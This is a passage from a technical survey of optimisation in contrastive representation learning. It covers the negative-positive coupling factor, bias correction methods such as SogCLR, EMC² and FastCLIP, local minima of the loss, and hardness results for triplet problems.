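The result is weaker for real networks because they do not map each class to a single point. A draw that includes negatives from the anchor's own class still carries some signal if a negative from another class is more similar to the anchor than all of them are. Such draws become rarer as the classes separate. The problem also arises only when the number of negatives, k, is large compared with the number of classes, C. If each of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs counts as its own class, the fraction of useful draws is still 0.99 at k = 16,382.

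More negatives also make the logistic loss fall more steeply as classes move apart, both when all classes sit at one point and when they form a simplex. The slopes need a separate check because the difference in loss between two distant points does not tell us how steep the path between them is. If the classes start at one point and move slightly apart, so that their average squared distance from their common mean is a small number V, the loss with k negatives falls by about (k/(k+1))·V/τ. The factor k/(k+1) is one half for a single negative and close to 1 for many, so going from one negative to many roughly doubles the push away from the single point. In the simplex arrangement with ten classes and τ = 1, the loss would fall by 0.22 per unit of extra gap between classes if there were one negative, and by 0.74 if there were 512.

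In this model, the conjecture has a clear mechanism for the hinge loss when k is much larger than C, but no such mechanism for the logistic loss. The calculation leaves out gradient noise and any local minima.

### The weight on the positive pair

The gradient of the logistic loss shows how individual negatives matter. Write s⁺ for the similarity between the anchor and its positive, and sᵢ for its similarity to the i-th negative. The loss on one draw is

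ℓ = −s⁺/τ + log(exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)).

Differentiating with respect to s⁺ gives −q/τ, where

q = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ))

is the probability that the classifier assigns to all the negatives together. Differentiating with respect to sᵢ gives qwᵢ/τ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) is the share of the i-th negative among the negatives. A gradient step therefore moves the anchor's vector in the direction

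(q/τ)·(f(x⁺) − Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ⁻)),

towards the positive and away from a weighted average of the negatives. The same factor q multiplies both parts. It is also tied to the loss by q = 1 − exp(−ℓ), so an anchor with a loss near zero produces almost no gradient.

Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, call q the negative-positive coupling multiplier and argue that it slows learning in two situations. When the positive is already close to the anchor, q is small, so the network learns little even from informative negatives. q is also small when all the negatives are easy, and the network then learns little from a positive that is still far away. Both problems are worse with few negatives. If the positive has similarity 0.8, every negative has similarity 0, and τ = 0.1, then q is 0.02 with the 62 negatives that a SimCLR batch of 32 photographs provides. It rises to 0.15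 for a batch of 256 and to 0.85 for 8,192.

Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained SimCLR network. The values of q clustered towards 0 with small batches, where they varied widely relative to their mean, and towards 1 with large batches. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which applies a similar loss to labelled data, shows mathematically that adding negatives enlarges the gradient from a hard positive, one whose vector is still far from the anchor's. A larger batch is also more likely to contain hard negatives.

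To remove q, Yeh and colleagues drop the positive from the sum inside the logarithm, which leaves

ℓ = −s⁺/τ + log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ).

The gradient keeps its form, but with q = 1. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and measured linear evaluation accuracy:

| Batch size | SimCLR | Decoupled loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 56.8% | 61.5% | 4.7 |
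| 128 | 60.6% | 64.3% | 3.7 |
| 256 | 61.8% | 65.9% | 4.1 |
| 512 | 64.0% | 65.8% | 1.8 |
| 1,024 | 65.1% | 66.1% | 1.0 |

The gain from decoupling shrinks once the batch is large enough to bring q near 1 by itself, as expected from the explanation. It also shrinks with longer training. At a batch size of 256, the gain was 7.1 points after 100 epochs and 4.1 after 200, so part of the benefit is faster learning. The headline gain of 6.4 points is less informative because it compares a decoupled run with tuned temperature, learning rate and augmentation against the untuned SimCLR baseline.

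If q were equally small for every anchor, it would act like a lower learning rate, which an engineer could offset by raising the rate. LARS, the optimiser that Chen and colleagues used for SimCLR at all batch sizes, rescales each layer's step by the size of its gradient, which largely cancels any factor shared by all anchors. Yeh and colleagues trained on ImageNet with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale, so part of their gain may come from larger steps and part from giving all anchors the same weight.

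Decoupling also changes the loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of optimisation. The simplex arrangement remains a minimiser, since the merging and spacing arguments of Awasthi and colleagues still apply. With a single negative, however, the decoupled loss is (s₁ − s⁺)/τ, which is minimised by any arrangement that merges each class into a point and makes the class vectors sum to zero. Four classes placed in pairs at two opposite poles give the same loss as a tetrahedron. This degenerate case does not arise at the batch sizes in the table. *Promise and challenges of heart chamber segmentation from non-contrast CT scans* (2026) uses the decoupled loss to avoid vanishing gradients when training a model that translates between types of heart scan.

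Near collapse to a single point, the gradient depends only weakly on k. There q is k/(k+1), so going from 510 negatives to 62 lowers it by only about 1%. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) describes the signal that prevents this collapse as weakening in proportion to the number of negatives. This is roughly right when the negatives are easy, since q is then close to Σᵢ exp((sᵢ − s⁺)/τ), but not near the single point.

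More negatives can also dilute the signal from a particular hard negative, because its share wᵢ falls as others join the sum. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) measures this in a model trained on images and text. The gradient from the hard negative, as a fraction of the pull towards the positive, was above 0.32 at a batch size of 256 and below 0.20 at 1,024. Even so, the benefits of the larger batch outweighed the dilution, since reducing it to 256 lowered performance by 2.16% (in relative terms) on general visual tasks and by 1.18% on tests of compositional understanding.

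### Why a small batch gives a biased gradient

The weights wᵢ also explain a second advantage of large batches. Suppose the goal is to contrast each anchor with every possible negative. The negative part of the loss is then τ log g, with gradient τ∇g/g, where g is the average of exp(s/τ) over all negatives. A random batch gives unbiased estimates of g and ∇g, but their ratio is a biased estimate of ∇g/g because division is not linear.

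For example, suppose half of all negatives have exp(s/τ) = 1 and the other half, the hard negatives, have exp(s/τ) = 9. At τ = 0.1, their similarities differ by only 0.22. In the full loss, the hard half receives 90% of the weight. A single sampled negative receives all the weight whether or not it is hard, so the hard half gets 50% on average. With two negatives it gets 70%, and with four it gets 83%. Small samples therefore give hard negatives too little weight, and averaging over more training steps does not remove the error.

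Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning*, analysed this bias for SimCLR. They proved that after T steps with learning rate η and batch size B, the expected squared norm of the full loss's gradient is at most a constant times

1/(ηT) + η + 1/B.

Longer training and a smaller learning rate shrink the first two terms, but the third remains. They conclude that SimCLR has an error of order 1/√B in the gradient norm, which would explain why its accuracy falls with smaller batches. An upper bound cannot establish this, since the actual error could be smaller. However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues give direct evidence of the bias in their 2022 paper, *Why do We Need Large Batchsizes in Contrastive Learning?*, which also studies a loss with infinitely many negatives per anchor. They found gradient bias in every case they tested, and with a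 correction they outperformed MoCo-v3, a strong contrastive method, using about half its batch size.

Whether the bias counts as optimisation error depends on the choice of population loss. If the target is the loss with k negatives, a batch that supplies k random negatives gives an unbiased gradient. The bias appears only when the target contains all negatives. In the latent-class model with equally likely classes, the two targets have the same minimiser, so the bias changes only the path that training takes towards it. On real data, a network may reach different solutions under the two targets.

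### SogCLR, EMC² and FastCLIP

Yuan and colleagues proposed SogCLR, which reduces the bias by remembering earlier batches. For each training image i, it stores one number, uᵢ, that estimates the average g for that image. Whenever the image appears in a batch, the algorithm updates

uᵢ ← (1 − γ)uᵢ + γĝᵢ,

where ĝᵢ is the estimate from the current batch and γ lies between 0 and 1. It then divides by uᵢ instead of ĝᵢ in the gradient. Because uᵢ combines negatives from many batches, it fluctuates less than ĝᵢ. The memory cost is small, about 1.2 million numbers for ImageNet. In their convergence theorem, the 1/B term that remained for SimCLR now shrinks with longer training. A different error remains, which depends on how much the similarities vary between altered copies of the same photograph.

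On ImageNet, SogCLR reached 69.4% in linear evaluation after 800 epochs with a batch size of 256. SimCLR reached 66.5% at that batch size and 69.3% at 8,192. At a batch size of 128, SogCLR scored 67.9% and SimCLR 64.5%. The lead at a batch size of 256 was 2.4 points after 100 epochs and 2.9 after 800, so SogCLR did more than speed up training. Yuan and colleagues also tested FlatNCE, a modified loss that *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) introduced to fix InfoNCE's failure in small-batch training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FlatNCE's lead over SimCLR fell from 1.8 points after 100 epochs to 0.4 after 800.

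It is less clear that SogCLR works because of its memory. Yuan and colleagues report 66.5% accuracy with γ = 1, which keeps no history, and 69.4% with γ = 0.7, but γ = 0.99 already gave 69.2%. In their pseudocode, γ = 0.99 gives past batches a weight of only 1%, which can hardly remove much bias. The pseudocode also leaves the positive out of the denominator, as the decoupled loss does. The accuracies listed for γ = 1 match SimCLR's to the last digit at all four training lengths, which suggests they come from the ordinary loss. If so, decoupling may account for most of the improvement.

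*EMC²* (Yau, Wai and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating g. The correct gradient is an average over negatives drawn with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), and *EMC²* samples from this distribution using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that doesn't require computing the normalising constant. For each anchor, the algorithm stores one current negative and proposes a random replacement. It always accepts a replacement that is more similar to the anchor. If the replacement is less similar by an amount a, it accepts with probability exp(−a/τ), which is 0.37 for a = 0.1 and τ = 0.1. Over many steps, it samples hard negatives as often as the full loss requires. The stored negative carries over from one training step to the next, so the sampling doesn't have to start again each time.

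Yau and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient norm of the full loss falls like 1/√T at any batch size. But for unit vectors, the constant in the bound contains exp(6/τ), which is about 10²⁶ at τ = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing over a realistic training run. In experiments on STL-10, a set of small photographs, EMC² outperformed both SimCLR and SogCLR at batch sizes of 32 and 256, and at 32 it trained about twice as fast as either. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a batch size of 256, it beat SimCLR and roughly matched SogCLR.

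*FastCLIP* (Wei, Ye and colleagues, 2024) scaled up SogCLR for CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with their captions. It keeps one running average for each image and one for each caption, and gradually lowers γ during training because early averages go out of date sooner than later ones. This schedule improved every variant tested. It raised SogCLR's average score over 38 tasks from 23.4 to 24.9 with 2.7 million image-caption pairs and a batch size of 1,024, and from 29.9 to 30.7 with 9.1 million pairs and a batch size of 2,048.

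In their largest experiment, Wei and colleagues used 315 million pairs and a batch size of 5,120. They measured ImageNet accuracy by matching pictures to class names, without training a classifier. FastCLIP reached 64.49%, and OpenCLIP, a standard implementation without running averages, reached 62.90%. The version of FastCLIP they used also learns its temperature under a different objective, so the bias correction may not account for all of the 1.59-point difference. A published OpenCLIP model of the same architecture had reached 67.0% with a batch size of 33,792 and 400 million pairs. We can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the larger batch, because the dataset was larger too.

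### When small batches lead to the same minimum

A biased gradient can still lead to the minimiser of the full-batch loss. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) determines when this happens for a finite sample of n positive pairs, optimising the vectors directly instead of training a network. The full-batch loss contrasts each pair with all the others. The mini-batch loss contrasts each pair only with the others in its batch of B pairs, and the paper averages this loss over a chosen set of batches.

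If the set contains every possible batch of size B, where B is at least 2, and n is at most d + 1, the two losses have the same minimisers. The minimiser is the simplex arrangement, with each pair at its own corner. Cho and colleagues proved a similar result for n = 2d, but only among arrangements in which the two members of each pair coincide and every vector has an opposite. There, the minimiser places one pair at each end of d perpendicular axes. Neither loss is a multiple of the other. As in the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, the number of negatives changes the loss but not where its minimum lies.

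The result fails if some batches are missing. For B = 2 and n at most d + 1, Cho and colleagues proved that no strict subset of the batches gives the full-batch minimiser. For example, if a network trains on four photographs using only the batches {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the loss is lowest when the two photographs in each batch are at opposite poles. Nothing keeps photograph 1 apart from photograph 3, so they can end up at the same point. In a numerical test with n = 8 and B = 2, gradient descent reached the predicted arrangement with the full-batch loss and with all 28 batches, but not with a subset.

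Actual training never covers every batch. With 1.2 million photographs, a batch size of 256 and 800 epochs of random shuffling, two given photographs have only about a 16% chance of ever sharing a batch. This is less serious than the theorem might suggest, because the theorem concerns a fixed subset of batches used repeatedly, whereas batches drawn afresh at random give an unbiased gradient of the average loss over all batches. A network also shares its weights across inputs, so separating two photographs moves similar ones too. Reusing the same batches in every epoch would be riskier. The theorem also assumes n ≤ d + 1, which real datasets rarely satisfy, and Cho and colleagues leave the general case open.

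SogCLR did worse than SimCLR in tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small photographs. In a task of retrieving matching images from corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, ordinary stochastic gradient descent scored 31.3% with the SimCLR loss and 23.6% with SogCLR. On Tiny ImageNet, the scores were 33.2% and 28.6%. Grouping hard pairs into the same batches raised SogCLR's scores to 30.0% and 33.3%. Correcting the bias therefore does not reliably improve the representation, and which negatives share a batch can matter more.

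### Flatness caused by distant noise

Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, proved that a contrastive loss can be so flat that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps. Noise-contrastive estimation fits a probability distribution to data by training a classifier to tell real data from samples of a known noise distribution, then recovering the data distribution from the classifier. This is a different problem from the one the conjecture concerns, so the result does not directly support the conjecture.

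In the paper's main example, the data and the noise are both normally distributed with variance 1, and their means are R apart. Training starts with the model equal to the noise, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The minimum loss is between 0.5 exp(−R²/8) and 2 exp(−R²/8). For R = 10, exp(−R²/8) is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Data and noise are then so easy to tell apart that even a poor model classifies almost perfectly. A model whose parameters are off by 0.5 has a loss only about 10⁻⁵ above the minimum. To reach the true parameters, gradient descent must cross a region where the gradient is exponentially small in R². Newton's method, which also uses curvature, needs exponentially many steps too at its usual step sizes.

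More noise samples would not reduce the flatness in this example, because Liu and colleagues already assume access to the exact population gradient. The loss is convex in the parameters, so local minima are not the cause either. In contrastive learning, however, the negatives come from the same distribution as the anchors, and some are usually similar to the anchor. In both settings, an easy classification task produces a small gradient. In the logistic contrastive loss, adding negatives makes the task harder and raises q, which counteracts the flatness.

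Liu and colleagues propose remedies that also fit this explanation. They divide each gradient by its length, so every step has the same size however flat the loss is. In the bell-curve example, the number of steps then grows only polynomially with R. By also replacing the logarithmic loss with an exponential one, they prove a polynomial guarantee for a broader family of distributions. With 2,000 training steps on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, normalised gradients converged much faster than ordinary ones under both losses.

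### Evidence from training runs

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of optimisation error as a function of k. Yau and colleagues came closest, using 500 STL-10 images with two fixed altered copies of each, a dataset small enough to compute the full loss and its gradient exactly. With a batch size of four, EMC² reached a squared gradient norm about a hundred times smaller than the other methods did, so the choice of algorithm affects how close training gets to a stationary point. However, a small gradient does not guarantee a low loss, and they tested only one batch size.

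Cho and colleagues measured how far trained vectors were from a known minimum by comparing their inner products with those of the ideal arrangement. After 500 steps with n = 8 and a batch size of B = 2, ordinary stochastic gradient descent had not reached the ideal arrangement, while methods that favoured high-loss batches nearly had. Small random batches can thus leave a substantial optimisation error after a limited number of steps, even when the target is correct. In further tests they varied n and d but kept the same batch size.

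Larger-scale experiments usually change several things along with k, including the number of updates per epoch. An epoch of ImageNet takes about 4,700 updates at a batch size of 256 but only about 146 at 8,192. *Breaking the Memory Barrier* (2024) reports that accuracy fell at a batch size of about a million. It gives two possible causes, which are that the learning rate was the same in all the experiments and that very large batches need longer training. Either would be an optimisation problem that comes with large k in practice but isn't caused by the extra negatives.

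Speech models make it possible to separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of negatives. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) points out that wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model, takes all its negatives from the same recording as the anchor, so changing the batch size doesn't affect their number or quality. The paper also cites earlier work in which as few as two negatives per anchor gave better performance, and concludes that the benefit of large batches may come from the batch size itself.

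In their Wikipedia experiment, Ash and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, but they measured accuracy and not the distance from the minimum loss. They attributed the drop in accuracy that remained without collisions to unstable optimisation, but without measuring that distance, this is still a guess. The latent-class model would allow a direct test, because its minimum loss is known for every k. An experimenter could fix the number of anchors and updates, tune the learning rate separately for each k, and record how far the loss is above the minimum when training stops.

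## Whether gradient methods can be trapped

A network can miss the global minimum even when its gradient is strong and unbiased, because gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero. Whether it can get trapped depends mainly on how freely the network can place its vectors. If the network can put each class vector anywhere and has enough dimensions, the logistic contrastive loss has no bad local minima, however many negatives it uses. Traps can appear when there are too few dimensions or the architecture restricts the vectors. For some artificial problems, even reaching a local minimum takes exponentially long.

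### Stationary points with three classes

Suppose three equally likely classes each occupy one point on a circle, with one negative and τ = 1. Four arrangements illustrate the terms:

| Arrangement | Loss | Type |
|---|---|---|
| All three classes at one point | 0.693 | Stationary, highest possible loss |
| Dogs and cats at one pole, lorries at the other | 0.441 | Saddle point |
| Dogs and cats at opposite poles, lorries at right angles | 0.398 | Not stationary |
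| Equilateral triangle | 0.365 | Global minimum |

At a stationary point, the gradient is zero. At a saddle point, some small moves lower the loss and others raise it. Here, moving the dogs and cats slightly apart lowers the loss, while moving both towards the lorries raises it. At a local minimum, no small move lowers the loss, and a global minimum has the lowest loss. Training may slow down at a saddle point, but random starting weights and the noise from small batches usually push it off. A local minimum that is not global is a more serious danger.

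### Why enough dimensions remove the traps

Write v_c for the vector of class c and G for the table of cosines, with G_cc′ = v_c·v_c′. When each class is a single point, the logistic loss on a draw with anchor class c and negative classes c₁ to cₖ is

log(1 + Σᵢ exp((G_ccᵢ − 1)/τ)).

This is a convex function of the entries of G. If d is at least C, the possible tables also form a convex set, because the average of two cosine tables is another cosine table. Every local minimum of a convex function on a convex set is global.

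The loss is not convex in the vectors themselves. Rotating the triangle by 180 degrees gives another optimal arrangement, but averaging each vector with its rotated copy gives the zero vector, which raises the loss to 0.693. The network's weights add further non-convexity.

Limiting the dimension also makes the set of cosine tables non-convex. In one dimension, every class sits at +1 or −1. One arrangement puts the lorries opposite the other two classes, and another puts the cats opposite the other two. The average of these two arrangements' cosine tables has cats and lorries at opposite poles and dogs at right angles to both, which requires two dimensions.

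Gradient descent moves the vectors, not the table G, so we need to show that a local minimum in the vectors is also one in the table. We can use a standard argument from semidefinite programming. Suppose the vectors are at a local minimum and some direction u is perpendicular to all of them. Let S_cc′ be the rate at which the loss rises with G_cc′, and let M be S with Σ_c′ S_cc′G_cc′ subtracted from the diagonal entry for each c. Because the gradient is zero, Σ_c′ M_cc′v_c′ = 0 for every c.

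Now tilt each class vector by a small amount εa_c along u. To leading order, the loss changes by ε² Σ a_c a_c′ M_cc′, summed over all pairs. At a local minimum, this sum cannot be negative for any choice of the a_c, so M is positive semidefinite. For any other cosine table G′, convexity then gives

L(G′) − L(G) ≥ Σ S_cc′(G′_cc′ − G_cc′) = Σ M_cc′G′_cc′ ≥ 0.

The equality holds because both tables have ones on the diagonal and Σ M_cc′G_cc′ = 0. The last step holds because M and G′ are positive semidefinite. No other table has a lower loss, so the local minimum is global.

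If d is greater than C, an unused direction exists. If d = C and the vectors span the space, M must be zero and the conclusion still holds. With three or more classes, d = C − 1 is also enough. When the vectors span that space, M has rank at most one, and its off-diagonal entries are positive because the loss rises with every cosine, so M is again positive semidefinite. The loss over freely placed class vectors therefore has no bad local minima once the dimension is large enough for the simplex arrangement.

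This holds for every k, every temperature and any class probabilities. Extra negatives therefore do not create local minima in this setting, so if they make the global minimum harder to reach, as Awasthi and colleagues suggested, they do so in some other way.

The argument also applies when every input has its own vector, provided there are at least as many dimensions as inputs or the local minimum leaves some direction unused. SimCLR has only 128 dimensions for 1.2 million photographs. The network must also be able to move each vector independently. A ResNet-50 cannot do this, because it has about 25 million weights and the vectors contain about 150 million numbers.

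### Four classes on a circle

Bad local minima can occur when there is one dimension fewer than the simplex needs. In one example, four classes lie on a circle, with one negative and τ = 0.5. Two common classes each have probability 0.4, and two rare ones each have probability 0.1. The four form a square, with the common classes at opposite points and the rare ones midway between them. The loss there is 0.282, and any small rearrangement along the circle raises it.

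A better arrangement, with a loss of 0.279, puts the common classes next to each other, 130 degrees apart, and the rare ones 24 degrees apart on the opposite side. Reaching it from the square would require one class to pass through another, which raises the loss. The square remains a bad local minimum in the limit of very many negatives. In three dimensions it becomes a saddle point, because moving the common classes above the plane and the rare ones below it reduces the loss.

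On a circle, the number of local minima that can trap gradient methods can grow very quickly with the number of classes. At τ = 0.1 with one negative, the loss is convex in the angles as long as all classes stay more than about 22 degrees apart. Ten nearly equally likely classes have room for this spacing, and each of their 181,440 possible orders around the circle, not counting rotations and mirror images, has its own local minimum. These minima have almost the same loss, so stopping at the wrong one raises the loss only slightly.

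A circle is an extreme case because points in higher dimensions can go around each other. But physicists simulating electrons that repel each other on an ordinary sphere find that the number of local minima grows rapidly with the number of electrons. It therefore seems plausible that a contrastive loss has many local minima with similar losses for a million photographs in 128 dimensions. The electron results do not prove this, because the contrastive loss has a different repulsion and also pulls positives together.

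### Linear and ReLU encoders

Theorems about actual encoders are more limited. Pokle, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning*, studied a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input is a list of zeros with a single 1, so its output vector is one column of the weight matrix with the negative entries set to zero. With columns of length one and infinitely many negative examples, they proved that the contrastive loss is lowest exactly when every input has its own output unit. In the same model, losses without negative examples have infinitely many other global minima, including some that do not map every input to the same point.

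The theorem identifies the global minima but does not rule out bad local minima, which are easy to construct. If every entry in a column is negative, that input's vector is zero and stays zero under small changes to the weights. When all the other inputs already have their own units, no small change lowers the loss. But this trap is unlikely at a random start. With 50 output units, the chance that a given column is entirely negative is about 10⁻¹⁵.

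Pokle and colleagues also trained encoders on 1,000 synthetic inputs built from ten hidden features. For each feature, they recorded its highest cosine similarity with any unit's weights. In a simplified SimCLR, the median over features was at least 0.92. The lowest was 0.83, 0.90 and 0.57 when each feature was active with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Gradient descent recovered most features from random weights but sometimes missed one. The 0.57 could indicate a local minimum, but the global minimum for this noisier data might also match the features imperfectly.

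A different approach comes from Tian (2022), in *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization*. A gradient step on the logistic loss is equivalent to a step that increases a weighted sum of squared distances between different inputs, minus the distances between positives. The weights are larger for negatives that lie close together, and they stay fixed during the step. If we freeze them permanently and use a deep linear network, which has several layers but no ReLUs, the objective becomes

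½ tr(WXWᵀ),

where W is the product of all the layers' weight matrices and X is a weighted covariance of the inputs. Tian proved that almost all local optima of this objective are global when every layer's weights have a fixed overall size and X has a positive eigenvalue. The exceptions involve ties between the largest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the layers above the first.

This landscape is favourable, but its optimum is a poor representation. Like the first principal component, it maps all inputs onto a single line, along the direction in which X is largest, so three classes cannot form a triangle. In real training, the pair weights change after every step, so classes that are close together start to repel each other more strongly. The theorem does not cover this interaction, which Tian leaves for future work.

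Adding even one ReLU can create bad local optima. Tian showed this for a two-layer network with a single hidden ReLU unit, where each input contains only one of several perpendicular patterns. The unit ends up responding to one pattern, and the starting weights determine which. For example, suppose training maximises 3a² − 2ab + 2b², where a and b are the weights on two patterns and a² + b² = 1. Responding only to the first pattern gives 3, and responding only to the second gives 2. From the second, making a slightly positive lowers the objective, and making it negative doesn't help because the ReLU then outputs zero for the first pattern. A linear unit could use the negative weight and reach 3.62. A network with more hidden units can respond to several patterns, but Tian does not fully describe how it trains.

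### Encoding hard problems in triplets

The results above concern the quality of local optima. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines how long it takes to reach one. It studies triplets of an anchor, a positive and a negative, each weighted by the triplet's importance.

The answer uses two classes of problems. PLS (Polynomial Local Search) contains problems in which a computer can quickly find a starting solution, evaluate any solution, and either improve it with a small change or confirm that no such change helps. CLS (Continuous Local Search) is the counterpart for continuous problems, such as finding a point where gradient descent stops. A problem is hard for one of these classes if a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in the class quickly. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

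Yan and colleagues proved that maximising the total weight of satisfied triplets is PLS-hard, even if the goal is only a local optimum. They also proved that finding a stationary point of the triplet loss is CLS-hard in every fixed dimension. For a triplet (x, y, z) of weight w, this loss is

w · max(‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(z)‖² + α, 0),

where α is the margin.

The proof for the triplet loss encodes a quadratic program, which asks for the minimum of a quadratic function of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number becomes the position of an item on a line, and two extra points stay fixed at 0 and ½. With these fixed points, placing every item at the same position is no longer an automatic solution. The margin is 1, so the expression inside the maximum is never negative and the loss is exactly quadratic. With weight 1, three of the triplets contribute:

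- (x, 0, ½): x + ¾
- (x, y, 0): y² − 2xy + 1
- (0, ½, y): 1¼ − y²

Weighted combinations of such triplets can produce any quadratic function, up to a constant. For example, give weight 1 to (x, 0, ½) and (y, 0, ½), and weight 1.5 to (x, y, 0) and (0, ½, y). The total loss is x + y − 3xy + 4.875, which has a local minimum of 4.875 at x = y = 0 and the global minimum of 3.875 at x = y = 1. Four triplets can therefore trap a gradient method. With many items, finding any stationary point is as hard as finding one for a quadratic program, which earlier work had shown to be CLS-hard.

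For the discrete problem, the proof starts from a graph with weighted edges. The task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that moving any single node does not increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. Yan and colleagues place the nodes on a line and use heavily weighted triplets to force each node into one of two segments, on either side of a point X. An edge between u and v becomes the triplet "u is closer to X than to v", which is satisfied exactly when u and v are on opposite sides.

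Researchers had already constructed graphs on which this search takes exponentially many moves from a particular starting point. Yan and colleagues converted these graphs into triplets on which local search makes exactly the same moves, so it can take exponentially many there too. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about PLS.

### From worst cases to real training

The search can be exponentially long only when the triplets have very unequal weights, because weights with many digits allow a huge number of tiny improvements. If all m triplets have the same weight, every improving move raises the number of satisfied triplets by at least one, so the search makes at most m improvements.

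On a smooth loss with moderate weights, gradient descent needs at most a constant times 1/ε² steps to find a point where the gradient is smaller than ε. The worst-case hardness therefore matters mainly when ε must be extremely small, and engineers stop training long before reaching that precision.

The construction differs from ordinary contrastive training in other ways. Its margin is so large that no triplet ever reaches zero hinge loss, whereas in practice many soon do. It uses a fixed number of dimensions and hand-picked triplets rather than natural data. The theorem does not cover the logistic loss that SimCLR uses, or the effect of training a large network instead of placing points directly.

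In experiments, however, Yan and colleagues found that local search usually converged quickly from random starting positions, even on their hard instances. *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which popular methods usually reached near-zero training error on various triplet losses. The hardness theorems are therefore weak evidence that optimisation error explains the shortfall of real networks. It is still unknown whether random starts avoid the slow paths in general.

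### Triplet problems after the Unique Games proof

Other hardness results concern the largest fraction of triplets that can be satisfied, and several relied on the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. The conjecture was that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied together from games in which almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it as a claim that such problems can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly.

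Placing items at random on a line satisfies half of all triplets on average. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) proves that, if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than half in any number of dimensions, even when some placement on a line satisfies almost all the triplets.

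Chatziafratis and Makarychev (2022), in *Triplet Reconstruction and all other Phylogenetic CSPs are Approximation Resistant*, had proved a similar result for items at the leaves of a tree. Each triplet specifies which two of three items belong closest together, and a random tree satisfies one third of the triplets on average. Under the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably more. In July 2026, *Strong Refutation of Ordering, Phylogenetic, and Ordinary CSPs* still listed this result as conditional.

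OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, and Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that it comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. According to the summary in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof gives a polynomial-time method for converting 3SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, into unique games. Together with the earlier conversions from unique games to triplets, this method makes both triplet results unconditional NP-hardness theorems. An efficient algorithm that beat the random baseline would now imply P = NP. The proof does not affect the PLS and CLS results of Yan and colleagues, which do not rely on the conjecture.

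For contrastive training, these theorems mostly show that minimising the loss and satisfying many triplets are different goals. When the embeddings are unit vectors with as many dimensions as there are items, the triplet loss is a convex function of their pairwise cosines, so efficient algorithms can minimise it to any desired accuracy. Finding a placement that satisfies most triplets can still be NP-hard in that setting.

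The hard instances contain a small share of contradictory triplets, arranged so that an algorithm cannot easily identify which ones to leave unsatisfied. In the latent-class model without overlap, contradictions arise only from collisions, and the simplex arrangement satisfies every other triplet. The problem is also easier for trees when all the triplets are consistent, because a polynomial-time algorithm from 1981 finds a tree that satisfies them. Arvanitakis and colleagues also cite an efficient approximation method for items on a line when the data include a constant fraction of all possible triplets.

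## What a restricted network can represent, and when restriction helps

A real encoder has a fixed number of output dimensions, and its architecture limits which functions it can compute. Either restriction can cause approximation error, L(f₁) − L(f₀). Having too few dimensions usually adds little error. A limited architecture can add more, but it sometimes produces a better representation than the ideal minimiser, because the contrastive loss can have useless minimisers that the architecture cannot express.

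### Too few dimensions for a simplex

The cosine matrix for the simplex arrangement of C classes has ones on the diagonal and −1/(C−1) everywhere else. Multiplying it by a vector whose entries sum to zero scales that vector by C/(C−1), while multiplying it by the all-ones vector gives zero, so its rank is C − 1. The cosine matrix of vectors in d dimensions has rank at most d, so the simplex arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions.

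With 1,000 classes and SimCLR's 128 dimensions, the simplex is out of reach. The Welch bound limits how close the vectors can come to it. The eigenvalues of the cosine table sum to C and at most d of them are above zero, so their squares sum to at least C²/d. This is also the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting the C ones on the diagonal and averaging over the other C(C−1) entries gives

average squared cosine ≥ (C − d)/(d(C − 1)).

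Here the right-hand side is 0.0068, so at least one pair has a cosine of magnitude 0.083 or more, compared with 0.001 in the simplex. Random directions would have a typical cosine of magnitude 0.088, so the best arrangement spreads the directions only slightly more evenly than a random one.

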